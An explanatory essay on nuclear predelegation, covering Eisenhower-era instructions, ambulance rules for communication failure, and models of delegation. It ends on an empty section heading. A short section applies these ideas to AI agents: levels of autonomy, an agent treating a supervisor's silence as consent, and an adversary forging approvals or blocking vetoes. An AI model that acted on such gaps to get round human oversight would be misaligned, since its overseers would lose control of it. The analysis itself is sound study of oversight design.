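# How fear of losing communication pushes authority down to subordinates, and whether it will push it to AI agents

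## What does it mean to give authority in advance?

Predelegation is permission, given in advance, for a subordinate to take a decision that a superior normally keeps, under stated conditions. A clear written example comes from the United States in 1959. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the country's most senior officers told the head of Strategic Air Command, which flew the long-range nuclear bombers, that the president had authorized certain commanders to use nuclear weapons without a fresh order from him. They described this as "an emergency measure" and gave the reason in the same sentence: "communications may be disrupted by an attack". (The memorandum bears no date, but the State Department lists it among papers of December 1959.)

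The permission went only to named officers, the "Authorizing Commanders", and applied when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or by someone empowered to act in his place. It lasted only until the commander could talk to one of them again, so a president who predelegates on these terms gives up the decision temporarily.

Commanders were given authority in advance long before nuclear weapons existed. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a 2017 chapter comparing nuclear with cyber command, Feaver and Geers point out that for centuries commanders, especially naval ones, left home with orders about what to do once they were out of reach. Only the size of the delegated decision was new in the 1950s.

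### Succession and devolution

Predelegation differs from two other arrangements for a missing leader. Under presidential succession, the office passes to another person with all its powers. In the United States it goes to the vice president, then the Speaker of the House, then the president pro tempore of the Senate, then the cabinet secretaries, starting with the oldest department. Under devolution of command, only military command passes down, from the president to the secretary of defense, then to the highest-ranking officer, and so on. Under predelegation, the president keeps both the office and the command, and a subordinate has permission to do one particular thing.

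Feaver and Geers prefer predelegation to both succession and devolution. Succession is slow, a nuclear attack could kill many of the successors at once, and few of them would know the war plans. Devolution has weak legal footing and can create what they call "multiple presidents". If contact with one official returns and then drops again, two people may each believe they are in command. Predelegation avoids this in principle, because the original holder takes the decision back as soon as contact returns. They concede that this would be difficult in a fast crisis, so the advantage is probably smaller than it looks.

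### Standing, conditional and subdelegated authority

The rules for ambulance crews in California illustrate the remaining distinctions. A crew can give a patient some treatment on its own, but for anything further it needs an order from a base hospital, whose staff direct crews by radio or telephone.

Standing authority is permission that stays in force until somebody withdraws it, so the person who holds it doesn't need approval for each act. For example, the Imperial County Emergency Medical Services Agency's *Base Hospital Contact* (2025) lists treatments that crews can start without contacting the hospital, even when the radio is working.

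Conditional authority takes effect only when a stated event occurs. Under the San Diego County Emergency Medical Services Office's *Communications Failure* (2025), a crew that has tried and failed to reach a base hospital may give treatments that otherwise need the hospital's order, if it reasonably judges that delay may endanger the patient. The crew must keep trying to get through, make a verbal report as soon as it does, and file a form within 24 hours. A busy radio channel counts as a failure only after the crew has made reasonable attempts to reach more than one hospital.

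Officials choose whether a crew gains authority when it loses contact with a physician. In Yolo County they decided it should not. Under the Yolo County Emergency Medical Services Agency's *Communication Failure* (2018), a crew that can't reach a physician still may not give treatments that require a physician's order. Yolo accepts some risk that a patient will go without treatment, whereas San Diego accepts some risk that a crew acting alone will do the wrong thing.

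Subdelegation means passing delegated authority further down. A San Diego paramedic who was cut off from the hospital and told a trainee to decide about the drug would be subdelegating. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified government papers, President Eisenhower did not want nuclear authority subdelegated to officers such as the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe without his specific approval.

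### Always, never, and who decides

A medical error hurts one patient, but an error in either direction with nuclear weapons could do so much harm that planners want two guarantees at once. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of an official Department of Defense handbook, states the requirement that a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorizes it, and never in any other environment or for any other reason. These guarantees create the always/never dilemma, because measures that strengthen one tend to weaken the other.

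The "always" half depends on communications more than one might expect. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* quotes a reliability figure used by US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces today. The figure is the probability that crews receive a valid launch message and then do everything necessary to carry it out, so even a perfect missile counts as a failure if its crew never receives the message.

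Feaver and Geers add a third demand, civilian control, at a level far above what anyone asks for with conventional weapons. Civilian control can fail even when the "never" guarantee holds. A general who fires within the terms of a predelegation has valid authority, so the guarantee has held, but no civilian decided that this particular attack called for a nuclear weapon.

The three demands conflict in the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon unusable until someone enters a code. If the president's staff keep the code, neither a rogue crew nor a general who disagrees with the president can fire the weapon, so the lock serves both "never" and civilian control. But the code then has to reach the crew, and if an attack cuts communications first, the crew can't fire the weapon, so the lock fails "always".

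Giving the commander the code beforehand lets the commander act when cut off, but the lock then no longer restrains the commander. Feaver and Geers conclude that for predelegated authority to work, an officer must hold everything a legitimate launch order requires. That officer could therefore make an unauthorized order look authorized to everyone further down the chain of command.

Sailors worried more about the "always" side. After a February 1986 Harvard conference on fitting such locks to Trident submarine missiles, a writer for the Naval Submarine League raised the possibility that the locks would make the missiles considerably less reliable. According to Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* (2025), submarine crews kept some technical ability to launch without contact until 1997, when the Defense Department finished installing a coded device on the missiles.

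Feaver and Geers list civilian control among both the advantages and the drawbacks of predelegation. These entries are mostly consistent, because they compare predelegation with different alternatives. Predelegation seems to give civilians more control than devolution does, since a president writes the terms and can make them as tight as he likes, but less than a live order does, since an officer judges whether the terms fit the facts.

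### Three ways for a link to fail

"Loss of contact" covers several different troubles, and the cure for one can be useless or even harmful for another.

With a **cut link**, no message gets through, whether because of an attack or a dead battery. One remedy is another route. San Diego County Emergency Medical Services Office tells crews to use a different hospital, a mobile phone or a relay through the dispatch center. Governments can harden and duplicate their networks, although Feaver and Geers think a network that could survive every worst case would be prohibitively expensive. They call predelegation "essentially free" by comparison, though that counts only money. When the other routes run out, conditional authority is the natural fallback.

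Communication can fail even when the line works. In San Luis Obispo County, the County of SLO Emergency Medical Services Agency's *Communication Failure* (2017) includes cases where a paramedic gets through but no nurse or physician is available to give orders. The military counterpart is decapitation, an attack that aims to kill or cut off the leadership so that its forces cannot act. If the president is killed, extra radios won't help, and the forces need either a successor who can give orders or permission the president gave beforehand.

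With a **deceived link**, the receiver gets messages that the superior didn't send. The clearest example is spoofing, which means sending a false signal that the receiver takes for a true one. The receiver needs authentication, meaning codes or procedures for checking who sent a message. More radios or more advance permission won't help.

Silence can also mislead a commander. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the Atlantic commander to identify every possible means of contact ahead of time and be ready to use them. He could assume that an attack on the United States had occurred only after establishing that communications were impossible. That inference is reasonable, but an officer at sea may be unable to tell a failed communications network from a destroyed capital. Making authority conditional on silence worsens the problem, because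 anyone who can cut off communications can bring about the condition. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, describes Eisenhower tightening the wording so that no commander would take up the authority "through accident or misinformation".

A **slow link** carries true messages both ways and still takes longer than the decision allows. The White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964), which the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy wrote for President Lyndon Johnson, separates this case from the others with unusual clarity. Bundy described four emergencies. In two of them, an air or space attack on the United States and an imminent missile attack from the sea, commanders could act without contacting the president if the delay would make it impossible to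 stop the attack. In the other two, retaliation for a nuclear attack on the country and a reply to a major assault on US forces at sea or abroad, they had to make every effort to reach him. (In the case of an assault on US forces, that meant every effort consistent with saving the command.)

For the first pair, the commander could go ahead even if the telephone worked perfectly, so hardening the line would have made almost no difference. Earlier warning helps with a slow link, as does standing authority over a narrow class of acts. The 1959 phrase "time and circumstances" covered both a slow line and a dead one, so it is hard to tell from the wording alone which fear led to the permission.

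An attack on a computer network may do its damage before even a local commander has gathered evidence. Feaver and Geers suggest that the proper analogue of nuclear predelegation in that case might be "the automated authority to respond", which a machine would hold instead of a subordinate.

### What the human does when a machine acts

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of its own actions, using tools such as a web browser, without approval of each step. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define the term more loosely, as software that contains one or more AI models and takes actions within some environment. Their definition includes a program that asks before every click. They distinguish an agent's ability from its autonomy, which they define as the extent to which it is designed to operate without its user's involvement.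 A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult the user before each action, while a program that can only call a calculator has a lot if it runs unsupervised all day. Military officers are familiar with this distinction, because what a bomber commander was able to do differed from what he was allowed to do.

Three degrees of human involvement matter most when communication is lost. A human may approve each act before the agent takes it. A human may supervise with a veto, so that the agent goes ahead unless somebody says no. Or a human may do neither and find out afterwards what the agent did.

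Researchers use finer scales. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea machines. Feng and colleagues have five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the approver level, the agent turns to the user only when it meets an obstacle it can't resolve or a risk that someone has specified beforehand, so the user does not approve each act. An observer can watch and press an emergency off switch, which amounts to a crude veto. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, includes a rival scale on which "AI as a consultant" means an AI that waits for a human to call on it. That is nearly the reverse of Feng and colleagues' consultant level, where the user is the consultant and the agent takes the lead.

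The labels matter less than how an agent treats silence from its human supervisor. If the human must approve each act, the agent treats silence as a refusal, so it stops at the next decision when it loses its link. Under a veto, it treats silence as consent and carries on. If the human neither approves nor vetoes, a lost link doesn't change what the agent does, but it removes the human's chance of finding out. An enemy who wants to make an agent act has to forge an approval if the agent waits for one, but only has to block the human's refusal if the agent works under a veto. A veto also fails, even without an enemy, if the agent acts faster than its supervisor can read.

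An agent's user may also be another AI system. Feng and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that passes a medical question to a specialist agent and so becomes that agent's user. In command terms this can be subdelegation, and the person who asked the chatbot may never have heard of the specialist agent.

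## When does fear of a lost link make delegation worth the risk?

Authority that takes effect when the link fails is useful only if an attack comes, but it can cause a disaster whenever the link fails for a more ordinary reason. A small model shows how leaders might weigh the benefit against the risk. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones for nuclear war.

### A small model

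Let *a* be the chance of an attack in a fixed period, such as a year, and *d* the chance that the link is down if an attack comes. In that case, a subordinate who holds authority acts rightly with chance *c*, which avoids a loss of size *B*. If no attack comes, the link is down with chance *f*, and the subordinate then acts wrongly with chance *e*, doing harm of size *M*.

Under central control, a subordinate who is cut off does nothing in either case. Authority conditional on a lost link therefore beats central control when

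*a* × *d* × *c* × *B* > (1 − *a*) × *f* × *e* × *M*

The left side is the average gain per period and the right side is the average harm. Suppose *a* = 0.01, *d* = 0.5, *c* = 0.8, *f* = 0.1 and *e* = 0.02, and *B* and *M* are both 100. The gain is 0.40 and the harm is 0.198, so leaders should delegate. If *e* is 0.05, the harm rises to 0.495 and they should not. The gain and harm are equal when *e* is about 0.04.

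So the decision depends on whether an officer who has lost contact in peacetime makes a terrible mistake one time in fifty or one time in twenty, and leaders probably could not find that out beforehand. They need an even more reliable officer if a wrongful act does more harm than a rightful one prevents. With *M* at 1,000, the break-even value of *e* falls to about 0.004, or one mistake in 250 peacetime losses of contact.

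If leaders give a subordinate standing authority, rather than authority only when the link is lost, the subordinate can make the same mistake while the link is up, and the harm rises tenfold to 1.98. The gain stays at 0.40, because leaders with a working link can order the right response themselves.

When a link is always too slow, leaders have no such condition to use. In the model, *d* and *f* both become 1 because the superior can never answer in time. The gain doubles to 0.80, but the subordinate must keep *e* below about 0.008.

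### What silence tells the subordinate

Rearranging the inequality separates what the subordinate learns from the silence from everything else:

[*a* / (1 − *a*)] × (*d* / *f*) × (*c* / *e*) × (*B* / *M*) > 1

Multiplying the first two factors gives the odds that an attack is under way when the link is down. In the example, the odds are about 0.05, so roughly 95 silences in 100 are false alarms. Delegation is still worth the risk because this subordinate is forty times as likely to act rightly in an attack as to act wrongly without one. Nobody could be that accurate from the lost link alone, so the subordinate would need other evidence, such as radar or reports from neighboring units.

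The ratio *d/f* measures how much more often the link fails in an attack than at other times. The table varies only the values for the link, keeping *e* at 0.02 and the other values as before.

| Link | *d* | *f* | Chance that silence means attack | Gain | Harm | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5% | 0.40 | 0.198 | Delegate |
| Almost nothing but an attack breaks it | 0.5 | 0.001 | 83% | 0.40 | 0.002 | Delegate |
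| Often fails in bad weather | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2% | 0.40 | 0.594 | Central control |
| Hardened against attack | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2% | 0.16 | 0.198 | Central control |
| Fewer everyday faults | 0.5 | 0.02 | 20% | 0.40 | 0.040 | Delegate |
| Both kinds of failure halved | 0.25 | 0.05 | 5% | 0.20 | 0.099 | Delegate |

A link that only an enemy attack would break strongly favors delegation. With *f* at 0.001, leaders would come out ahead even if the officer fired every time the line went dead. When the link also fails in bad weather, silence says little, and the same officer with the same judgment is no longer worth the risk. (An enemy who wants the subordinate to act can also cut the link on purpose, so *f* isn't just a fact about the equipment.)

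Delegation can make sense even when silence isn't informative. A paramedic's radio presumably fails about as often whether or not the patient needs a drug, so *d/f* is close to 1. But patients often need treatment, and the paramedic can examine them. A missile launch is rarely warranted, and the officer can't check for himself whether it is.

### Two ways to strengthen a link

Making the link more reliable can weaken or strengthen the case for delegation, depending on which failures engineers prevent. Hardening it against attack lowers *d*, so the subordinate is needed in fewer attacks. In the table, that is enough to make central control the better choice. Repairing everyday faults lowers *f*, which makes silence a stronger sign of attack and delegation safer. If engineers halve both, the better choice stays the same but matters less.

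A government that improved its communications and delegated more at the same time may still have feared losing contact, even if it appears not to have. The improvements may have reduced the false alarms that had made delegation too dangerous.

In the model's starting example, a link that never failed would save up to 0.50 per period, provided that leaders always gave the right order. Delegation saves a net 0.40 minus 0.198, or about 0.20, so leaders would choose it only if they couldn't build a perfect link or didn't want to pay for one.

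### Deterrence

The calculation so far treats the chance of attack as fixed, but delegation might lower it. An enemy who believes that killing a few leaders will prevent any retaliation has a reason to try. If the enemy knows that subordinates can retaliate on their own, killing the leaders achieves much less.

Even a small effect of this kind could outweigh everything else in the model. Suppose an attack does 500 units of damage that no response could prevent. If delegation lowers *a* from 0.01 to 0.009, it saves 0.5 per period, more than the whole gain of 0.40. Shooting down a bomber saves the city it was heading for. Retaliating after the city is destroyed may save very little, so *B* is small and deterrence may be nearly the only benefit.

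Delegation deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. Feaver and Geers note that revealing some of the policy helps deterrence, but revealing too much helps an enemy work out how to defeat the system. The United States kept its arrangements highly classified. Complete secrecy would make sense mainly if leaders wanted a working fallback more than a threat.

### When the subordinate wants something else

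The model also assumes that leader and subordinate agree on the right action. Economists have studied what happens when they disagree, mostly in companies. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior who knows too little to judge a proposal will usually approve it, so the subordinate has real authority even though the superior could say no.

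In their model, a superior and a subordinate each investigate a set of possible projects, and either may fail to learn anything. Let *p* be the chance that the superior learns which project is best and *q* the chance that the subordinate does. (These letters differ from theirs, to avoid a clash with the model above.) The superior's favorite project is worth *V* to her. The subordinate's favorite is worth a fraction *k* of that to her on average, so *k* measures how closely their aims agree. Leaving aside the cost of investigating, she can expect

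- *pV* + (1 − *p*)*qkV* if she keeps formal authority
- *qkV* + (1 − *q*)*pV* if she gives it away

For given values of *p* and *q*, giving up the right to overrule her subordinate reduces the superior's expected payoff by *pq*(1 − *k*)*V*, because she loses only when both of them know the facts and they disagree. When she has lost contact, she knows very little about what he can see, so *p* is near zero and the right is worth almost nothing to her.

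In exchange, she gets more initiative. Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate whom nobody can overrule works harder to learn the facts, which raises *q*. An officer who expects to decide alone might study the war plan more carefully than one who expects an order.

They also argue that a superior with less time investigates less thoroughly and is more likely to approve whatever the subordinate proposes. In the case of a slow link, a president with a working telephone and only a few minutes to judge a warning keeps formal authority, but the officers who brief him may already hold much of the real authority. Refusing to predelegate preserves less civilian control in that situation than it appears to.

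The theory fits nuclear weapons poorly in two ways. In the basic model, the project that the superior or the subordinate likes best still does the other some good, which is hardly true of a mistaken nuclear strike. Aghion and Tirole acknowledge that full delegation can be the wrong choice where a subordinate could impose very bad decisions. They also conclude that superiors should tend to delegate decisions that matter relatively little to them, and to people they can trust. Few if any decisions matter more to a president than a nuclear strike, so only a very severe fear of being cut off could justify delegating it.

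Leaders can have good reason to delegate even when the link works. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compares delegating to a better-informed subordinate with asking the subordinate for a report and then deciding. He finds that the superior should delegate unless their aims differ too much relative to the superior's uncertainty.

Suppose headquarters must decide how many truckloads of ammunition to release to a depot. The right number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Only the depot's officer knows it, and he always wants ten more truckloads than headquarters would. The score for each decision is the square of its error, so lower is better.

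If the officer decides, he takes ten truckloads too many every time, for a score of 100. If he only reports, headquarters suspects him of padding his figures, so he can credibly convey only whether the right number is below or above 30. Headquarters then sends 15 or 65 truckloads, for an average score of about 308, so it does better by letting him decide. But if he wanted thirty extra truckloads, his reports would be worthless, and headquarters would do slightly better by sending 50 every time (about 833) than by letting him decide (900).

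Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the superior worse off unless the conflict of interest with the subordinate is extreme. Giving up the veto may be good advice for a company, but it would be much less persuasive as advice about weapons, where a single bad act can outweigh all the good ones.

People don't delegate quite as the theory predicts. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which a manager and a worker had to choose one of three projects. Only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three, both wanted the same project, and in the fourth their interests were opposed. The manager could either decide after hearing from the worker or let the worker choose, with or without ruling out some projects.

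Given the payoffs, a manager who delegated should have let the worker choose among all three projects if the chance that their interests agreed was above 70%, two if it was between about 52% and 70%, and only one below that. Managers who delegated did tighten the restrictions as interests diverged. But managers often kept the decision and relied on workers' messages, and how closely interests matched had no clear effect on whether they delegated. Workers were more honest in their messages than the simpler predictions implied, because they almost always told the truth when interests agreed.

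Both results have parallels in military command. A president can limit a predelegation to certain weapons or targets, much as the managers ruled out projects. And if people prefer to ask for advice and make the decision themselves, a cut link takes away that option.

### What happened when companies improved their links

If poor communication pushes authority down, better communication should pull it back up. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of ambassadors, who a century ago could decide even matters of war and peace because their governments were so hard to reach. Cheaper communication left them with few major decisions.

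In their theory, a worker can learn to solve a problem or pass it up to a manager. Workers learn less and managers decide more when asking becomes easier, but workers can solve more problems alone when information becomes easier to get. In the model above, communication technology changes *d* and *f*, while information technology improves *c* and *e*.

To test this, Bloom and colleagues combined a 2006 telephone survey of plant managers with data on the technology their firms used. The sample covered about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. They asked how much a plant manager could invest without approval from headquarters, and who really decided on hiring, new products and sales. They used intranets, private networks linking a firm's sites, as their measure of communication technology, and software that combines a company's records in one system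 as their measure of information technology.

Plant managers had less autonomy in firms with an intranet, by about 0.19 of a standard deviation, and more autonomy in firms with the software, by about the same amount. The estimates imply that if the share of firms with intranets rose by 60%, average autonomy would fall by about 0.04 of a standard deviation. This is a small shift, though Bloom and colleagues point out that it equals the effect of a 38% cut in the share of employees with degrees. For production workers, the effect of intranets was too uncertain to distinguish from zero in the main analysis.

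A firm that already wanted central control might have bought an intranet for that reason. To account for this, the researchers used differences between countries in the price of leased telephone lines, which affect some industries more than others. Where lines were expensive, the industries that depended on them had fewer intranets and their plant managers had more autonomy. This supports the view that intranets cause firms to centralize, although the researchers concede that their statistical test was weaker than they would have liked.

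I think the study is decent evidence that communication affects who decides. It is much weaker evidence about the fear of losing communication, because these firms were responding to the everyday burden of asking headquarters and nobody was threatening to cut their lines. Wargames come closer to testing the effect of that fear.

### Is predelegation worth it for nuclear weapons?

Feaver and Geers argue that predelegation is cheap and reversible, and that it is lawful because the advance instructions take the place of the order the president would have given.

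Each of these advantages has a drawback. Predelegation may cost almost no money, but in the starting example its expected harm is still 0.198 per period. On the law, Feaver and Geers note that the government should publish presidential delegations of authority in the Federal Register, its official journal, but never did so for nuclear weapons. They also warn that political leaders have to understand what they have approved, or civilians and officers may discover in a crisis that they understood the instructions differently.

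Their main objection is that whoever can act alone can also act without permission, and this risk exists even when the link works. The chance *e* covers only mistakes made during a silence, so the model needs another term for deliberate misuse at any time. In the starting example, a misuse probability of about 1 in 500 per period would cancel the entire advantage of delegating.

Delegation can go wrong even when the officer is loyal. Feaver and Geers describe commanders who feel pressure to "use them or lose them" when their weapons are under threat, while civilians might accept the loss to keep a war from growing. General Curtis LeMay, then head of Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet planes massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. He presumably thought this was right, but a president might have seen it as starting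 a nuclear war.

Careful drafting can only partly solve this, because the president has to write the terms for situations he can barely imagine. Narrow terms may not cover what happens, and loose ones leave the officer to decide what the president would have wanted.

The number of people who hold the authority matters as well. Feaver and Geers report that up to seven senior commanders had it at various times between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. Suppose that seven officers lose contact together, that each errs independently with a chance of 2%, and that any one of them can do the full harm. The chance that at least one errs is about 13%. The expected harm rises to about 1.3, while the gain can't exceed 0.50 however many officers are ready to act. (Identical machines might not err independently, since they could share the same fault.)

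The case for delegation is stronger for defensive weapons, such as the nuclear-tipped missiles once meant to destroy incoming bombers. There is little time to use them, so a crew that waits for an order is more likely to miss the target. A mistaken launch may also do less harm, because the warhead would explode mainly in American or Canadian airspace instead of on enemy territory, where it would invite escalation. Allies under the explosion might reasonably object, and Feaver and Geers call the threat to other states' territory one of the policy's most sensitive problems.

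On computer networks, the answer depends on whether the delegated act is blocking an attack or striking back. An administrator can block malicious traffic without knowing who sent it, and Feaver and Geers point out that administrators already have the authority to do this. Striking back could harm an innocent party, because the attack may have come through someone else's machine. Feaver and Geers therefore expect any advance authority for cyber commanders to be mostly defensive.

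## Why did US presidents give commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons?

In August 1945, after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman told military leaders not to use another atomic bomb without his explicit approval. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025), a history of presidential control from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, traces this rule from Truman to Biden. It notes an early exception in 1951, during the Korean War, when Truman gave General Matthew Ridgway "qualified authority" to use nuclear weapons, though no need for them arose.

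Truman had a moral reason for keeping the decision to himself. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) quotes him telling defense officials in 1948 that "this isn't a military weapon", because it wiped out women, children and unarmed people. His successor, Dwight Eisenhower, first relaxed this rule for weapons to which that objection hardly applied.

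### Air defense came first

In the mid-1950s, American planners feared a surprise attack by Soviet bombers, and antiaircraft weapons had trouble hitting fast planes at high altitude. A nuclear warhead made up for poor aim by destroying everything within a large radius. In February 1955 a panel of scientists and engineers under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recommended making such warheads the main armament of air defense and giving the military "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads". Eisenhower granted that authority on April 18, 1956, and the first of the weapons, an air-to-air rocket called Genie, entered service in January 1957.

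In air defense, the problem was that communication was too slow. According to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010), the panel thought the minutes after a warning would be too few and too hectic to get the president's permission and still have time to shoot. General Earle Partridge, who ran the country's air defenses, told a magazine in 1957 that he wouldn't have to wire Washington before firing. He expected to be "on the phone talking to people when the thing went off".

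This decision was easier than the ones that followed for several reasons. The warheads were small and would explode high above the ground. The panel calculated that firing them all would release about as much energy as a single strategic bomb, and it dismissed the added radioactivity as "of no consequence at all". The targets were bombers on their way to American cities. In his 1964 summary for President Johnson, White House aide McGeorge Bundy recalled that Eisenhower had believed the decision was "very much less serious" when the weapons would hit only military forces.

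The public seems to have agreed, or at least not to have minded. Partridge gave his interview with the Pentagon's approval, and it drew little reaction. The Pentagon later withdrew its permission to discuss the subject, but its message was so broadly worded that Partridge wasn't sure it applied to him. After a *New York Times* reporter picked up the story in October 1958, the Pentagon issued more precise rules.

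The historian Christopher Bright, whose book the National Security Archive drew on, is more worried about these weapons. They made up as much as a fifth of the US nuclear arsenal in 1961 and were deployed across the country. Bright suggests that their numbers, combined with the advance authority to use them, may have made them among the most dangerous nuclear weapons.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted only conventional warheads used around Florida, unless events elsewhere pointed to a wider attack. General John Gerhart, the air defense commander, said that most of the country's Nike-Hercules missile batteries had no conventional warheads. An officer in the chiefs' war room checked and found that there were two at each of 34 sites. The battalion that Gerhart sent to Miami did carry conventional warheads, so the restriction could work there. Extending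 it nationwide would have left most batteries with almost nothing to fire.

### The authorization of May 1957

Officials had evidence that their nuclear procedures were slow even in peacetime. In March 1956, the Department of Defense (1956) warned Eisenhower in a letter that a practice alert the previous June had revealed possible serious delays in transferring atomic weapons from civilian to military custody. The letter concerned only custody, and the department stressed that transferring a weapon gave nobody authority to use it. The same month, Eisenhower asked the State and Defense Departments for a broader policy on advance authorization.

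A draft from February 1957 covered slow communication with the president as well as lost communication. According to the summary in Wellerstein (2020), *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, a commander could act if he was "unable to obtain a decision by the President" or if he judged that time and circumstances did not permit one. The draft ruled out nuclear weapons against minor attacks, limited their number and size to what was necessary, and told the commander to report their use to the president immediately.

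Lost communication was the easier of the two conditions for diplomats to accept. *Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Smith and Bowie, 1957), a May 15 memorandum to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, recommended that he accept advance authority for the head of Strategic Air Command in case a nuclear attack prevented communication with the president.

Eisenhower approved the authorization a week later. It repeated the existing permission for air defense and added three new ones:

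- defense of US territory against attack from the sea
- defense of US forces abroad and in international waters against Soviet or Chinese forces
- retaliation for a nuclear attack on the continental United States

Before the new permissions could take effect, the Defense Department had to write detailed instructions, the State Department had to agree to them, and Eisenhower had to approve them. This took about two and a half years.

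### The disputes of 1958

Eisenhower met with the two departments on June 27, 1958. The State Department had said it was politically very useful for the president to keep control over nuclear weapons, but Dulles did not press the point. He was more worried about allies. According to Burr, he thought the instructions were bound to leak to allied governments, which might then restrict the use of nuclear weapons from their soil or even try to expel American forces.

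Eisenhower responded by keeping the instructions secret. Only six or seven top commanders would read them, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. The departments were to make just three copies of the amended draft, and each commander would eventually receive one sealed copy of his own orders.

Dulles also got the text changed so that commanders defending US forces abroad would have to respect any agreements with the host country. But the State Department had to review those agreements and, where Dulles thought it appropriate, try to revise any that kept US forces from defending themselves.

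Eisenhower also had doubts, saying at the meeting that giving the authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", but he accepted that the need for speed might require more delegation.

James Lay, the National Security Council's executive secretary, reviewed the next draft for the White House after it arrived in August. His questions show how hard it was to define the emergency in advance. *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* quotes a definition of "attack" as a major assault that posed an immediate and vital military threat, yet one of the draft's examples was a single submarine trying to enter a major American port underwater.

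The draft also let commanders assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack was Soviet or Chinese. Lay asked whether it might belong to a Middle Eastern country. He also noticed that a commander defending his forces could strike attackers inside Soviet or Chinese territory. With long-range weapons, this defense might amount to retaliation.

Eisenhower kept editing the instructions. In a November 1959 letter to Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defense, he worried about "giving license" to the Pentagon and the commanders. He asked Gates to meet the commanders in person and make sure they all understood the letter and spirit of the instructions the same way.

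### The instructions, clause by clause

The general instructions were revised between January 1959 and May 1960, and the Joint Chiefs turned them into separate orders for each command. Parts of the orders for Strategic Air Command, Atlantic Command and European Command are public.

The president gave advance authority to use nuclear weapons to the heads of certain large commands. According to the National Security Archive (2001), either the secretary of defense or a top commander could order retaliation if the United States had suffered a nuclear attack and nobody could reach the president or his successors.

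Burr lists the attacks that could trigger the advance authority: missiles launched at the United States from a submarine, attacks by missiles or aircraft on a major US force, a major assault on an area abroad that major US forces occupied, and a nuclear attack on the United States itself. At sea and abroad, the enemy had to be attacking major forces "with the evident intention of rendering them militarily ineffective", so small incidents did not qualify.

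Except where they mentioned missiles, the clauses on US forces abroad did not require the enemy to have used nuclear weapons first. Burr gives the example of Soviet-led armies invading West Germany and overwhelming the American troops there with conventional weapons. If the head of European Command could not get a decision from the president in time, he could have started a nuclear war himself. Eisenhower had reservations about this but approved it.

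Besides the warning against accident and misinformation, Eisenhower wanted it to be very clear that before retaliating, a commander had to know for a fact that a nuclear attack had struck the continental United States.

The orders from the Joint Chiefs of Staff were based on the assumption that after a nuclear attack on the country, the president would know about as much as the Defense Department did about the attack's strength and source. He would therefore order the response himself, unless he and the department's responsible officials could no longer communicate immediately.

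The authority ended once the commander could reach the president again, so there had to be a way to stop an attack already under way. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had the Atlantic commander warn his bomber crews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets. The published text mentions only "manned" forces, and nobody could have recalled a launched missile.

The government still keeps much of the text secret, including several full pages of the orders to Strategic Air Command. Those pages contain most of the procedures and the passage on what the commander may do after an attack if he can't reach the Joint Chiefs. Historians also don't know exactly how the instructions fitted with the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the national plan for nuclear war that the military first drew up in 1960. The National Security Archive notes that early versions of the plan called for massive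 use of nuclear weapons at the outset, which is hard to reconcile with instructions meant to keep a war limited.

### Why did Eisenhower accept the risk?

In his 1998 article "Ike's Hair Trigger," which Burr describes as the basic study of Eisenhower's decisions, the political scientist Peter Roman asked why "civilian leaders willingly reduced their control on such a critical area" and accepted greater danger. In 2001, Burr thought the question was still hard to answer.

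Presidents gave commanders this authority partly because they feared a surprise attack. Kos and Gibbons trace the policy to worries about a nuclear Pearl Harbor, which became acute after North Korea suddenly invaded the South in 1950. The stated reason was that an attack might disrupt communications. This better explains the authority to retaliate than the authority to use nuclear weapons in air defense, where officers expected the telephones to work.

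Burr finds that Eisenhower, who had commanded the Allied armies in Europe, also had great confidence that his senior commanders would not overstep their orders. Most of his edits to those orders were meant to prevent honest misunderstandings.

Letting commanders answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons probably seemed less reckless to Eisenhower than it does now. American and NATO plans in the 1950s already called for early use of nuclear weapons in a major war in Central Europe. If the president was going to give that order anyway, delegation mainly changed who gave it. Eisenhower also believed that Soviet leaders would not choose to destroy themselves, so he thought commanders were unlikely ever to use the authority.

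According to the National Security Archive, presidents also used the instructions to restrict commanders, so that a battle over Berlin, for example, would not automatically become an all-out war. By 1964, an isolated commander whose forces came under attack overseas could strike the attacking forces, but not the Soviet Union itself. This authority was narrower than the wording that troubled Lay in 1958, so Eisenhower or a successor must have tightened it in between.

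### Admiral Felt and the Pacific

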